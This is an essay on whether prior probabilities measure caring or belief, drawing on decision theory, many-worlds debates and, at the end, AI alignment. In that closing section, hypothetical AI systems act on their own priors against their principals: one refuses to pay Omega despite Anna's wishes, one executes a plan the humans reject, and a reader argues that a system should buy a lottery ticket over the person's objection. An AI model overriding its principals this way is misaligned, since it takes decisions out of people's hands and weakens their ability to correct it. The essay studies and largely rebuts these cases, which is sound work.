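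Garrabrant has the couple choose the option with the highest geometric mean of their expected utilities, which is the option with the highest product if the partners count equally. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0.2, 0.8 and 1 to the husband and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 to the wife. Without California, Boston scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and Atlanta scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback gives him 0.84 and her 0.26, for a product of about 0.218. The same chance with Boston as the fallback gives him 0.96 and her 0.2, for a product of 0.192.

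If the job falls through, a trickster might offer to switch the couple to Boston for a penny. A couple that had forgotten the California worlds would pay, even though it could have planned on Boston for free, but Garrabrant's couple refuses. He thinks it can make sense for one person to treat their own different preferences the same way.

One reader objected that the husband could take Boston and compensate his wife, which might be better for both of them. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming compensation wasn't practical. Another reader suggested that the couple's joint utility could depend on whether the job offer came, with Atlanta worth more than Boston only if the offer didn't come. This explains that choice, but if the 80% chance had been of having to live in Atlanta, the same couple would fall back on Boston. A utility function that covers both cases has to depend on what might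 have happened instead, so it no longer assigns a value to each world on its own.

The method also gives the right answer for the two books. Suppose one part of the agent wants the poem to survive and another wants the history to survive, and each part's score is the weight of the worlds where its book survives. Either mixed policy scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and either uniform policy scores 1 × 0 = 0. If the worlds had weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixed policies would score 0.09 and still win. The weights still express how much each world counts for each part of the agent, but the agent's overall value is no longer a sum. This agent would prefer the mixed policies even if only one world existed, because they are fair to both parts, whereas the original agent preferred them because it wanted both books to survive.

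### Harsanyi's argument for sums

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding value across worlds. Suppose that each member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If we treat each world as a member of the group, total value is a weighted sum across worlds.

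The theorem doesn't apply to Garrabrant's couple because its joint preferences don't maximise expected utility. One of his readers cited Harsanyi to argue that these are only a rule for settling disagreements, not preferences. The theorem doesn't apply to the agent with the two books either, even though that agent can maximise expected utility over combinations of worlds. Suppose a single coin toss decides what happens in both worlds. Under one plan, both worlds save the poem on heads and the history on tails. Under the other, the first world saves the poem and the second the history on heads, and they swap on tails. Each world has an even chance of saving each book under either plan, so the plans are equally good for each world taken alone. The agent still prefers the second plan, because it is certain to save both books.

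Given the theorem, the agent therefore needs a reason to prefer a plan that is no better for anyone in either world. Such a reason is hard to find if all value is value for somebody. But if variety matters in itself, or if it matters how lives in different worlds compare, the agent has a reason, and Harsanyi's condition of indifference is too strong.

Even if the condition is right, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, because they depend on the unit we use to measure each world's utilities. That fits the caring reading, on which the weights come from the agent, but the agent then has to choose a unit for worlds that differ greatly.

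### Large and small worlds

If two equally simple universes have the same prior weight, but one has 10²⁰ people and the other has 10³⁰, the larger one matters 10¹⁰ times as much when every life counts the same. Paul Christiano points to universes whose populations are too large to write in ordinary notation but which seem only about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours. For someone who values every life equally, these universes outweigh everything else.

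Christiano answers that he doesn't care 10¹⁰ times as much about the larger universe. He might care twice as much, 1.000001 times as much, or no more at all. Within a single universe, he thinks twice as much flourishing is much closer to being twice as good. He says this means he cares less about each individual life in a big universe. If the two universes matter equally, one life in the smaller is worth 10¹⁰ lives in the larger.

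To make this more intuitive, Christiano suggests imagining the smaller universe copied 10¹⁰ times. The copied universe takes little more information to describe, and there are already far larger universes made of such copies. But he doesn't reach his view by counting only distinct experiences, an approach he thinks also has some crazy consequences. In the same discussion, Nate Soares found it counterintuitive that a life should matter less in a big universe, and was unsure whether an extra identical copy of some happy people is worthless or doubles the value. Christiano thought there was a roughly even chance that people who always care overwhelmingly more about some larger universe have preferences that can't be made consistent.

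His view can be written as a weighted sum in two ways. The agent can give the two universes weights of 0.5 each and count a life as 1/10²⁰ in the smaller one and 1/10³⁰ in the larger. Or it can count every life as 1 and give the larger universe a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰ and the smaller one the rest. Both lead to the same choices. If the weights were beliefs, the two versions would be very different, because someone who held the second would be almost certain that the universe was small. As measures of caring, they differ only in whether an improvement is measured by the number of lives saved or by the fraction of the population saved. Garrabrant's distinction between weights and utilities doesn't determine which unit to use.

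The agent has less freedom to choose between putting a discount in the prior weight and putting it in the utility if its own policy affects the population. Suppose it could settle empty galaxies and turn a universe of 10²⁰ people into one of 10³⁰. If each life counts for less as the population grows, the discount depends on the policy. A prior weight can't depend on the policy, so the discount has to go into the utility. If the discount depends instead on how many people the universe has room for, as with OSAC's caps, it is the same for every policy and can go into either. Christiano's two judgements diverge here, because settling the galaxies both enlarges the population and multiplies the flourishing within a single universe. An agent has to decide which of these it cares about before it can decide how much of its concern for a world belongs in the weight.

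## Whether caring can do the work of belief

An agent can move a discount for large universes from its utilities into its weights without changing any of its choices, but critics of the view that probability measures caring think it still matters whether those weights are beliefs. One reader of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* told Garrabrant that probability is how likely something is to happen, values are what you want to happen, and anyone who confuses them will probably lose a lot of poker games.

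The warning about poker is mistaken, because a player who cares about worlds in proportion to the usual odds plays every hand as a believer in those odds would. The rest of the complaint is harder to answer, because people use credences for more than choosing. They expect some events and are surprised by others, take experiments to confirm theories, and say that other people's credences are wrong. They also call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. If caring can't fill these roles, the caring reading describes something other than credence.

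In a discussion recorded in *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), the philosopher David Papineau allowed that someone who knows that every outcome of a quantum measurement will happen could treat the branch weights as a measure of caring. But he distinguished the caring that goes with wanting, which is up to each person, from the caring that goes with expecting, which has to respond to features of the world. A defender of the caring reading has to choose which kind prior weights express. If they are like wants, it is hard to see how anyone's weights could be mistaken, and if they are like expectations, they seem to be beliefs.

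David Albert, the philosopher whose talk Papineau was commenting on, proposed a test for whether someone gives an outcome more weight or simply likes it more. He imagined a man who gives more weight to branches in which he is fat. The man is offered two buttons, with no branching involved. One certainly makes him fat and the other certainly makes him thin, and both come with the same sum of money, in case he enjoys money more when he is fat. If he doesn't mind which he presses, he is treating fatness as a weight. A change in weights can usually be offset by a change in utilities, but the test avoids this problem because each button leaves only one outcome. No button leaves only one possible world, however, so nobody can apply the test to prior weights. For these, any difference between caring and believing has to be found in the other jobs that belief does.

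### Expectation and surprise

Speaker B in Garrabrant's imaginary conversation prepares for simple things to happen, and asks how that differs from anticipating them.

Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, defines anticipation in a way that would remove the difference between caring and belief. To anticipate an event is to think about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't. Anticipating an event is therefore a bet of time on it, and surprise is losing such a bet. Suppose an hour spent planning a picnic is worth 10 if Saturday is dry and nothing if it rains, and an hour spent planning an indoor party is worth 10 if it rains and nothing if it is dry. For someone who gives dry worlds a weight of 0.7 and rainy worlds 0.3, planning the picnic is worth 7 and planning the party is worth 3. With one free hour, this person plans the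 picnic and is surprised if it rains.

Explaining surprise by how much people prepare works less well when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a house fire tonight has a weight of 0.001. An escape plan would be worth 10,000 if the fire came, and an hour spent planning an ordinary evening is worth 1 if it doesn't. The weighted value of the escape plan is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and that of the other plan is only 0.999, so a sensible family plans for the fire. But the family doesn't expect a fire and isn't surprised by an ordinary evening. A shuffled pack of cards that came out sorted by suit would astonish people even if they had nothing to gain by planning for any order. The time people spend preparing depends on weight multiplied by stakes, but surprise seems to depend on the weight alone.

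Matolcsi could answer that a person expects whatever they would bet their time on if preparation were equally valuable in every case. This test needs a prize worth the same everywhere, and his best candidate is a new happy planet appearing somewhere far away. Someone expects hyperinflation to degree 0.1 if they would be indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it with a 10% chance from a random number generator. But he concedes that this test fails for some questions. If the bet is on whether we live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. If the bet is on how many alien civilisations exist, one more planet may be worth less in a universe already full of life. He keeps the word "probability" for subjects such as rain and inflation, and declines to give probabilities on questions like these.

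The reader of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* who thinks subjective expectations are meaningless had a reason for giving them up, which a coin example illustrates. The coin is either fair or biased to land tails nine times out of ten, and you think the two equally likely. Whenever it lands tails, you are split into nine copies. If you count each copy, and so expect tails more strongly, your expectation of tails is 9/10 with the fair coin and 81/82 with the biased one. Seeing tails would then raise your credence that the coin is biased from 50% to only about 52%, compared with about 64% (0.45/0.7) without the copying.

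Betting avoids this difficulty. Suppose each copy who sees tails can take a bet that wins 1 if the coin is biased and loses L if it is fair. Adding up the winnings of all nine copies, a policy of accepting is worth

0.5 × 0.9 × 9 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 × L.

The nines cancel, and accepting is worthwhile if L is below 1.8, the break-even point for someone who is 64% confident. So the question about bets has a clear answer, but the question about expectation doesn't. This counts against expecting things in proportion to the number of copies who will see them, but it doesn't show that a person with no copies expects nothing.

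### Whether evidence can confirm a theory

Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, asks what would go wrong if many-worlds quantum mechanics had no branch weights. She finds two problems. The practical problem is how to choose between a disaster in the branch where a particle's spin is up and a disaster in the branch where it is down, when one of the two is unavoidable. The epistemic problem is how any experiment could support the theory, since it predicts that every possible series of results will occur in some branch. Greaves points out that a theory of chance would have the same two problems if it specified which events are possible but not their probabilities.

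Caring in proportion to branch weights is an answer to the practical problem, but critics doubted that it could also solve the epistemic one. David Baker objected in 2006 that if a theory's predictions consist of advice about how much to care, it is unclear how an experiment could confirm or refute them.

Greaves had already conjectured in her earlier paper that caring is enough. Her argument adapts a standard defence of conditioning, in which a bookmaker exploits anyone who updates in another way. Suppose Alice gives a credence of 0.5 to a theory on which the up branch has a weight of 0.9, and 0.5 to a rival on which it has a weight of 0.1. Before the measurement, she cares about the up branch to degree 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she then sees up, conditioning raises her credence in the first theory to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Suppose that she would raise it only to 0.6. The bookmaker can then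 do three things:

- Before the measurement, he sells her a ticket for 90 cents. On up, it pays $1 if the first theory is true. On down, it refunds the 90 cents. Alice values it at 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90 dollars, so the price is fair to her.
- He also makes an even bet with her, in which she wins 15 cents on up and loses 15 cents on down.
- After up, he buys the ticket back for 60 cents, which is what it is now worth to her.

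The Alice who sees up has lost 90 − 60 − 15 = 15 cents. The Alice who sees down has her refund but has lost the 15-cent bet. If only one outcome occurred, Alice would be certain to lose money. Greaves argues that losing in every branch is just as bad, because Alice has no future outside those branches.

Greaves admits that the argument doesn't apply to an agent who insists that the result has nothing to do with the theory and always keeps the old credence. In this example, such an agent can avoid losing money only by valuing a $1 payment on "up, and the first theory is true" at 25 cents, not 45. That means caring about the up branch to degree 0.5 even supposing its weight is 0.9, so this agent doesn't care in proportion to the weights. She adds that nobody has offered another account of how evidence could confirm a branching theory, and that it would be suspicious if no evidence could.

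By the later paper, she no longer objected to saying that Alice is uncertain which result she will see, because an argument close to one of Wallace's had persuaded her. But she wanted a defence of many worlds that would succeed even if such talk made no sense. *Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold 2008) develops this defence. The evidence for quantum mechanics is largely statistical, so they argue that an account of how it supports the theory can't begin by assuming that the theory is true. On their account, statistical evidence can confirm a branching theory in the same way it confirms an ordinary probabilistic one.

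This requires Alice to use the weight of the branches that contain her result, rather than the fact that up occurred in some branch. Many worlds makes that fact certain whatever the weights are, so if she updated on it, every possible result would favour many worlds over a theory with one random outcome. Dawid and Thébault (2014) describe Greaves and Myrvold's weights as primitive and non-probabilistic. If that is right, the evidence supports many worlds only for people who already accept the weights as a guide to betting.

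Greaves's argument also keeps some ordinary belief, since Alice cares about branches but has a credence of 0.5 in each theory. An updateless agent on the caring reading must interpret that 0.5 as caring too. When this agent sees up, 90% of the caring that its choice can now affect belongs to worlds where the first theory is true, but the theory hasn't become more likely to be true. The agent will build the same instruments as a physicist who is 90% confident. But a physicist who asks whether the theory is true wants to know something about her own world, and the 90% only describes how the agent distributes its concern.

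### Explaining frequencies

Albert objected that the many-worlds account of probability can't explain what people have observed. For example, it can't explain why an experimenter who measures 1,000 atoms prepared with a weight of 0.9 for up finds about 900 ups rather than some other number. A questioner suggested that there are many more branches with such frequencies, just as there are many more disordered ways to deal a pack of cards than ordered ones. Albert replied that this explanation works for cards because we don't know the initial order of the pack, whereas in a branching world nothing is random, and before the measurement nothing is unknown. He thought people find the suggestion plausible because they half-consciously imagine that "the real me" lands in one of the branches at random.

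Another speaker answered that the experimenter sees these frequencies because that is the branch she is on. Albert said one could explain everything that way: "everything happens with certainty. Let's go home." The speaker thought people really want a reason to believe the theory more strongly, which Greaves tries to provide. Albert disagreed. He had asked why the frequencies came out as they did, without mentioning observers, rationality or degrees of belief.

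Greaves's account doesn't answer this question. How much Alice cares about her successors is a fact about Alice, and the dial would have shown the same results if she had cared differently. But her credences wouldn't explain the results either. An ordinary physicist's 90% confidence in up isn't the reason that 900 atoms went up. In a theory with real randomness, the chances explain the results, and people match their credences to the chances. Albert's objection is therefore a problem for the many-worlds view, which has no chances, more than for the idea that caring can replace belief.

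Papineau thought that nobody can explain why people should bet in line with the chances, so everyone has to accept this as a primitive principle. He compared an ordinary gambler with a dedicated one. The ordinary gambler wants money but chooses the bet with the highest expected value, which may lose, so one can ask why he pursues expected value instead of money. The dedicated gambler has plenty of money and wants only to make good bets, so the question doesn't arise for him. Papineau thought that someone who believes in many worlds is like the dedicated gambler, because once a bet has paid out in, say, two thirds of the branches by weight, there is no further fact about whether it "really" won.

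Albert replied that claiming you were never after the money makes things easier but avoids the difficulty. This is the changes-the-subject objection again, and it has some force against Papineau, because most people who buy a lottery ticket want to win, not just to make a good bet.

Calibration depends on frequencies as well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days and treats the days as independent. Worlds where it rains on between 670 and 730 of those days have about 96% of the weight. This follows from the weights alone, so a forecaster who interprets them as how much she cares about each world can still prove that the worlds where she is well calibrated get nearly all of her caring.

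Suppose it rains on only 400 days. If her weights favour worlds where the past is a guide to the future, she will lower her forecasts, whether she regards the weights as beliefs or as caring. If they are beliefs, she can also say that her forecasts were inaccurate, because a credence is an attempt to match the facts. A degree of caring isn't an attempt to match anything, so if the weights are caring, the weather doesn't show that she was mistaken to care most about worlds with more rain than hers.

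The weights can still represent some distinctions that the critics feared losing. One of Garrabrant's readers contrasted being 99% certain that God never intervenes with thinking there is a 1% chance of an intervention next week. Someone with the first belief could give a weight of 0.99 to worlds without interventions and 0.01 to worlds with one every week. Someone with the second could give all the weight to worlds where interventions happen at random, about once in 100 weeks. Both give a weight of 0.01 to an intervention next week. If one happens, the first person should prepare for another the week after, while the second should still treat another as a 1% possibility.

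### Not knowing which branch one is in

An explanation of quantum probability may require that Alice be ignorant of something. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue that she is ignorant after the world has branched but before she has looked at the dial. There are then two Alices with identical thoughts, and neither knows which branch she is in, even if each knows the complete quantum state. This self-locating uncertainty is ordinary ignorance about a matter of fact, so it doesn't require a caring measure.

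To work out Alice's credences, they assume that changes purely in the surroundings don't affect the probabilities she should give to the results of a local measurement. Suppose two devices measure the same particle. The first shows a heart or a diamond, and the second shows a club or a spade. In one set-up, the two equally weighted branches contain heart with club and diamond with spade. In the other, someone has rewired the second device, so the branches contain heart with spade and diamond with club. The argument is:

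1. Rewiring the second device doesn't affect the first, so heart has the same probability in both set-ups.
2. Someone interested only in the second device can treat the first as part of the surroundings, so spade also has the same probability in both set-ups.
3. Spade occurs with diamond in the original set-up and with heart after the rewiring.
4. So diamond has the same probability in the original set-up as heart has after the rewiring, which is the same as that of heart in the original set-up.

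The two branches are therefore equally probable. Sebens and Carroll extend the method to unequal weights and obtain the Born rule.

Theories can then gain support in the usual way. In their example, Alice thinks a particle is equally likely to be in a state with a weight of 0.9 for up or in one with a weight of 0.1. If she looks and sees up, her credence in the first state rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The bookmaker example has the same numbers, but here they describe what Alice believes about her own location, so no substitute for belief is needed.

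It is unclear how often such a moment of uncertainty occurs. After the device has recorded the result, the quantum state can be written as one Alice facing a divided world or as two Alices, each in her own world. These expressions are mathematically identical. Wallace prefers a version of the first picture, while Vaidman prefers the second, which Sebens and Carroll also adopt. One participant in the 2007 discussion suggested giving the experimenter a sleeping pill so that she wakes up after the branching, and added that branching is much faster than consciousness anyway. The reply was that, without the pill, she would have no time to wonder what is going on. Sebens and Carroll accept that some cases may have no period of uncertainty, but think they are atypical.

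Their approach also has trouble with choices made before the measurement, when Alice isn't uncertain. Suppose she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $50 if a particle's spin is down, and up and down have equal weight. After the branching, every Alice who hasn't looked will value the bet at 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = $5 and be glad to have it, so accepting it beforehand seems reasonable. But this requires a principle that people should act as their successors will want, and the obvious versions of that principle imply that some people who seem rational aren't.

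It also assumes that each successor cares only about her own branch. Suppose instead that the successors care about their average wealth, and that a second measurement happens only in the up branch. After the first measurement, there are two successors with +$30 and −$20, an average of +$5. After the second, there are three with +$30, −$20 and −$20, an average of about −$3.33. The same bet now loses money on average, even though nobody has seen a result.

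Sebens and Carroll consider this less urgent than confirmation. If the evidence supported many worlds, and many worlds required people to act differently, they should do so. One could also combine the two approaches, using caring before the branching and belief after it. But Sebens and Carroll's method does not help assign prior weights to whole possible worlds. An agent can be uncertain which possible world it is in, as on the second of Dai's four readings, but separate possible worlds share no quantum state that could give them weights.

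### Why the world looks simple

Garrabrant's speaker B answers the claim that we seem unlikely to live in a simple world by asking "Unlikely by what measure?" This reply also removes the usual reassurance about the future. Matolcsi points out that our observations are equally consistent with the sun continuing to rise and with it rising every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. On the caring reading, someone on 31 May prepares for another sunrise because they care less about worlds with arbitrary exceptions. They can't add that such worlds are improbable in any further sense.

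One reader tried to explain why the world looks simple just by counting programs. A program for simple laws can be extended with a rule that applies only if, say, two photons collide at a certain place and second in the year 3243. The longer program generates a world whose inhabitants will almost certainly never notice the difference. Since there are a great many such rules, most worlds might look simple from the inside even if all programs counted equally. Another reader objected that an added rule could just as easily create a giant black hole at the same place. Besides, a very short instruction can make a machine copy the rest of its input to its output, and most long programs that begin with this instruction generate worlds with no order at all. So it isn't clear that most programs generate worlds that look simple.

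The commenter cousin_it asked how evolution could have produced simplicity weights, and whether monkeys, fish or bacteria already had them. Garrabrant answered that even bacteria have something like them, since they work on the assumption that chemistry doesn't change over time. Minds that think in terms of simplicity evolve in worlds where such thinking works.

Garrabrant conceded that evolution would also produce minds that favour simplicity in worlds where simplicity works up to a certain time, after which the rules become complex. Natural selection has the same effect in a world that stays simple as in one that stops being simple tomorrow, because the two have had the same past. Evolution can therefore explain why people care more about simple worlds, or believe in them, without giving them a reason to. Someone who believes in a simplicity prior has the same problem, so the problem doesn't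 favour either reading of probability. Only reality fluid offers an explanation of why most observers find themselves in orderly worlds, and it does so by assuming that these worlds have more of the fluid.

### Wishful weights and mistakes

In the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a participant asked Dai why, if weights are a matter of caring, people shouldn't choose pleasant ones. The participant argued that if no fact determines which world is real, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, and it would be irrational not to adopt a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything turns out well. Since there are infinitely many worlds where one wins by default, the participant asked why anyone should work on the difficult ones. The participant also asked why simple worlds should get more attention than worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much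 of their skin they cover in red paint.

Dai replied that people don't do this for the same reason that they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a weight of one in ten million on winning $1 million, so it is worth 10 cents. Someone who switched to weights on which they always win would buy it. But they have to use their current weights to decide whether to switch, and by those weights switching leads to an expected loss of $1.90 on every ticket. They care about the worlds where the ticket loses, and new weights wouldn't help the people there.

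This protects ordinary people from wishful weights only if they don't already have them. Dai thought they don't, and that wishful thinking comes from a defect in human reasoning. On his account, part of his brain rewards him for anticipating good experiences, even when he does so only because he has reasoned badly. He therefore miscalculates what his own prior implies, and better reasoning would correct the error.

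The participant found this a good point but still wondered what they would experience. When they were younger, they had wished hard for things that then didn't happen. They took these memories as evidence that their experience would always follow a simple world, and admitted that this was a bit like saying that only one simple world is real. On the caring reading, the memories rule out worlds where the wishes came true, but not worlds where wishes will start to work tomorrow. Dai's answer explains why most people don't prepare for such worlds, but someone who cared mostly about them would not be making an error.

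In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant treats believing a statement as caring more about worlds where it is true, and tries to explain how such a belief could be wrong. A belief is terminal if a person holds it for its own sake, like a terminal value, and instrumental if they hold it because they think a terminal belief logically implies it. Instrumental beliefs can be wrong because the implication may not hold. For example, someone thinks that Garrabrant's coin is fair because they have a terminal belief in Occam's razor and coins have usually been fair in the past. Their belief doesn't follow, because they have overlooked that he chose this coin for a thought experiment. On this account, their belief in Occam's razor couldn't be wrong, because it is terminal.

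This accounts for bad inferences, but not for someone who reasons perfectly from limited information. If a stranger has no reason to suspect the coin, their weights imply 50%, yet most people would say the estimate is inaccurate. Garrabrant could say that the stranger would do better by their own weights if they learned more. For example, they could choose a more valuable policy if they could examine the coin before betting. So "your credence is inaccurate" can mean "you would bet differently if you knew what I know". This works well enough between people with similar weights.

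Another reader asked what happens if someone cares only about worlds where God exists but actually lives in one where God doesn't. Garrabrant answered that if the person's idea of God is logically consistent, they should act as if God exists, and that there is no sense in which they are objectively wrong. The reader who doubted subjective expectations gave a more extreme example, in which a person cares only about worlds where God will speak to them from the heavens tomorrow at 14:15, and so treats this as certain. That reader found this approach too lax but had no compelling argument against it.

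If nobody has spoken by 14:16, nothing this person does from then on affects a world they care about, unless someone there is predicting them, so every act is worth zero to them. Garrabrant says that when he observes that he isn't in an important world, he tries to improve the most important world he can still change, but this person has given no weight to any world they can still change. The silence has proved them wrong if their weights are beliefs, but if the weights measure caring, it has left them with nothing worth doing. That is a reason not to want such weights, but only for someone who already cares about the other worlds.

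### Facts of mathematics

Garrabrant gives an unknown digit of π an ordinary probability, and a reader's question suggests why. If the 10,000th digit is 3, the worlds where it is 3 are exactly the worlds where 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/10 to that digit being 3 can't mean that they care a tenth as much about the first set of worlds as about the second, because the two sets are the same.

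cousin_it thought that caring was the more natural notion even here. Say that you care about a hypothetical situation if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to keep your loved ones from dying in it. Take some distant digit of π. You would pay a penny to protect them if the digit is even, and another to protect them if it is odd, although one of the two cases is impossible. If you had only a limited time to run a decision theory, you wouldn't want one that ignored either penny. cousin_it concluded that a decision theory should start from what people care about and not from what exists.

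The penny example shows that a decision theory can't work only with possibilities that really exist. But it doesn't show that the weights on the two cases measure caring. Someone who cares only about what really happens, and who gives each case a credence of one half, would also pay both pennies. Unlike someone who cares about both cases, though, they would have no reason to pay for the odd case after working out that the digit is even, because there was never anyone in it to protect.

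Garrabrant's own account also requires credences about mathematics. Suppose an agent gives a world a weight of 0.2 but hasn't worked out whether the world's program ever produces living creatures. If it is 30% confident that the program does, and their lives would be worth 100, the agent should give the world a weighted value of 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. The 0.2 can be a measure of caring, but the 0.3 can't, because the program either produces creatures or doesn't, and more calculation could settle it. Instrumental beliefs also require such credences, since whether one belief implies another is a question of logic. If logic were also a matter of caring, nobody could make the mistakes that Garrabrant's distinction allows for.

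Caring can therefore replace one part of belief, the weighing of possible worlds against one another, where it guides choices and responds to observations just as credence would. It can also replace expectation, confirmation and error about the world, but only if we redefine them. Expecting an event then means that one would prepare for it if the stakes were equal. A theory gains support when more of what one can still affect lies in worlds where it is true. A mistake is a failure to follow one's own weights, or a lack of information as judged by those weights. Someone who accepts these definitions will behave much as before, but can no longer say that a forecaster with a terrible record and consistent weights was wrong about anything. An agent also still needs ordinary belief for calculation and logic, which it must use to work out what its caring recommends.

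## An AI system's prior as one of its values

If the weights an agent gives to possible worlds can measure how much it cares about them, two agents can differ in their weights just as they can in their utilities. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In one approach, value learning, the system works out a person's utility function and maximises it, but it also needs a prior. If the prior represents beliefs, a system with a poor prior is badly informed, whereas if it represents caring, the system's values differ from the person's.

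Dai accepted the parallel in the discussion under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He wrote that if weights measure caring, rationality plays no part in choosing the initial weights, and choosing them is a problem for moral philosophy, as choosing the right utility function already is.

### The same utilities with different weights

Suppose two worlds exist, one with a blue sky and one with a green sky. Anna and her AI system live under the blue sky. Both are updateless, and both value a dollar equally in either world. Omega asks the system for $100 of Anna's money, and pays someone in the green-sky world $10,000 if it predicts the system will hand over the money. Anna gives each world a weight of 0.5, but the system gives the green-sky world only 0.005.

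| | Gain under the green sky | Loss under the blue sky | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's weights | 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | +4,950 |
| The system's weights | 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 | 0.995 × 100 = 99.50 | −49.50 |

Anna wants the system to pay, and it refuses. They have seen the same sky and agree about what exists in both worlds, so more evidence won't change its decision. A designer who copied Anna's utility function perfectly would still build a system that acts against her wishes.

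The designer doesn't have to copy her weights and utilities separately, because choices depend only on their products. A system that gave the green-sky world a weight of 0.005, but valued a dollar there 199 times as much as a dollar under the blue sky, would make the same choices as her, because 0.005 × 199 = 0.995.

### What data can correct

People ordinarily treat a bad prior as a defect that data will correct, and for many questions they are right. Suppose Anna thinks a new medicine is equally likely to cure 90% of patients or 10%, while an AI system gives the 90% cure rate a weight of only 0.01. In a trial, nine of ten patients recover, which is 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely if the medicine cures 90%. Anna's odds become 43 million to one and the system's about 435,000 to one, so both recommend the medicine. An updateless system makes the same recommendation without revising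 its weights, because what it recommends after this result matters far more in worlds where the medicine works, since the result is far more likely there.

Data can also make up for an awkward choice of universal machine. Suppose the system's machine gives a false theory 2³⁰, or about a billion, times the weight of the true one. Thirty observations that are each twice as likely under the true theory cancel this advantage. But if both theories predict the same observations, the advantage never shrinks.

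Whether the world is a simulation is a question of this kind. Suppose a project is worth 10 if the world is what it seems and nothing if it is a simulation that ends tonight, while a party is worth 3 either way. Anna gives the simulation a weight of 0.1, so she values the project at 9 and works on it. The system gives the simulation a weight of 0.9, so it values the project at 1 and organises a party. Neither can observe anything today that would tell them which case they are in.

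Data can't help either if the prior gives the truth no weight. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi recalls a question from Dai about an advanced and trustworthy alien civilisation that claims to have a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives zero weight to worlds with such a device, and conditioning can't raise that weight above zero. A system with this prior would have to dismiss the aliens' claim whatever they showed it, even if Anna was willing to listen.

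The ordinary view is therefore enough for questions on which the evidence favours the truth, provided the system gives the truth some weight and can wait for the evidence. For an updateless system, the view is enough only if the system's choice also doesn't affect worlds where people see something else. Two agents that condition on what they see would both refuse to pay Omega, but they could still disagree about simulations and halting oracles.

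### Choosing by the person's weights

Stuart Armstrong, who devised anthropic decision theory, challenged Abram Demski to show how a system that optimised a person's true utility function could still fail to be aligned with them. Demski answered with *Policy Alignment* (2018). If μ_S is the system's prior, μ_A is Anna's and U_A is her utility function, a value-learning system picks the policy π that maximises

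Σ_w μ_S(w) · U_A(w, π).

Demski proposes that the system should try to maximise

Σ_w μ_A(w) · U_A(w, π)

instead, which he calls policy alignment. He compares this to updateless choice. An updateless agent avoids conflicts with its future selves by judging all their actions by its original prior, and a policy-aligned system avoids conflicts with Anna by judging its actions by hers.

In one of Demski's cases, the system and the humans disagree about a plan, and there is no time to find out who is right. Suppose the system gives the plan a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 100, while Anna puts those chances at 20% and 80%. The plan's expected value is +80 by the system's estimate and −60 by hers. A value-learning system carries out the plan, and a policy-aligned one doesn't. Demski concedes that a value learner might have set up safeguards against this situation, since people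 want a say in big decisions.

In another case, Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the system will take half the money, and $10 if it predicts that the system will take it all. The system's prior includes a proof of what Omega does, so it knows that the box contains $10 and takes it all. Under the weights of someone who hasn't seen the proof, a policy of taking half is worth $500, so a policy-aligned system could do much better. A reader objected that a proof of Omega's prediction would also settle what the system does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski answered that the system may not recognise this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms.

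One reader thought it absurd to tie a clever system to a person's beliefs. The reader argued that if the system knows the winning lottery numbers but has no time to explain how it knows them, it should buy the ticket even if the person would object. Demski replied that this depends on whether the person trusts the system's judgement about lotteries. If she does, letting it buy the ticket is better by her own weights. For a $2 ticket with a prize of $1 million, she only has to think that such claims are right more than once in 500,000 times. The same applies to any method of prediction that she trusts more than herself, so a policy-aligned system can use much knowledge that she lacks.

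The reader added that a system with the true utility function and, by magic, a prior that put all its weight on the real world would be good enough for him. Demski said that people would have no reason to trust it, and might reasonably shut it down as overconfident. On the belief reading, the reader has a point, because the system would be right and the people wrong. On the caring reading, a prior can't be right in that way, and a system that gave weight only to the real world would ignore other worlds that Anna cares about.

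Demski also admits that a system can't easily consult a person's weights about a policy she couldn't understand. Human weights are probably inconsistent, so the system would also have to work out which parts are mistakes. He later clarified that by "the human prior" he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not the one their behaviour shows.

### Whether there is a correct prior to find

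In a comment on the post, Dai suggested the name "policy alignment" and raised a consideration he thought more important than any of Demski's. If the weights measure how real each world is, he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to discover the correct prior and act on it. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn his prior.

Someone who wants an AI to find the correct prior is treating the choice of prior like a question in physics, and should worry if the AI merely copies human guesses. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi writes that there is no objective morality and that he decides by his own values, so he has no correct prior for an AI to find. An AI that replaced his prior with one it found more elegant would be replacing his values.

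But Dai wasn't sure that he had a prior worth copying. He was very confused about what his weights should be, and would happily change them if someone solved certain philosophical problems. Demski answered that a system acting on Dai's present weights would take this into account. Those weights imply that some arguments would change his mind, so the system might devote a lot of computing power to looking for those arguments. However, Demski only partly accepted updateless decision theory. He doubted that anyone's probabilities at one moment, especially about mathematics, should be fixed forever.

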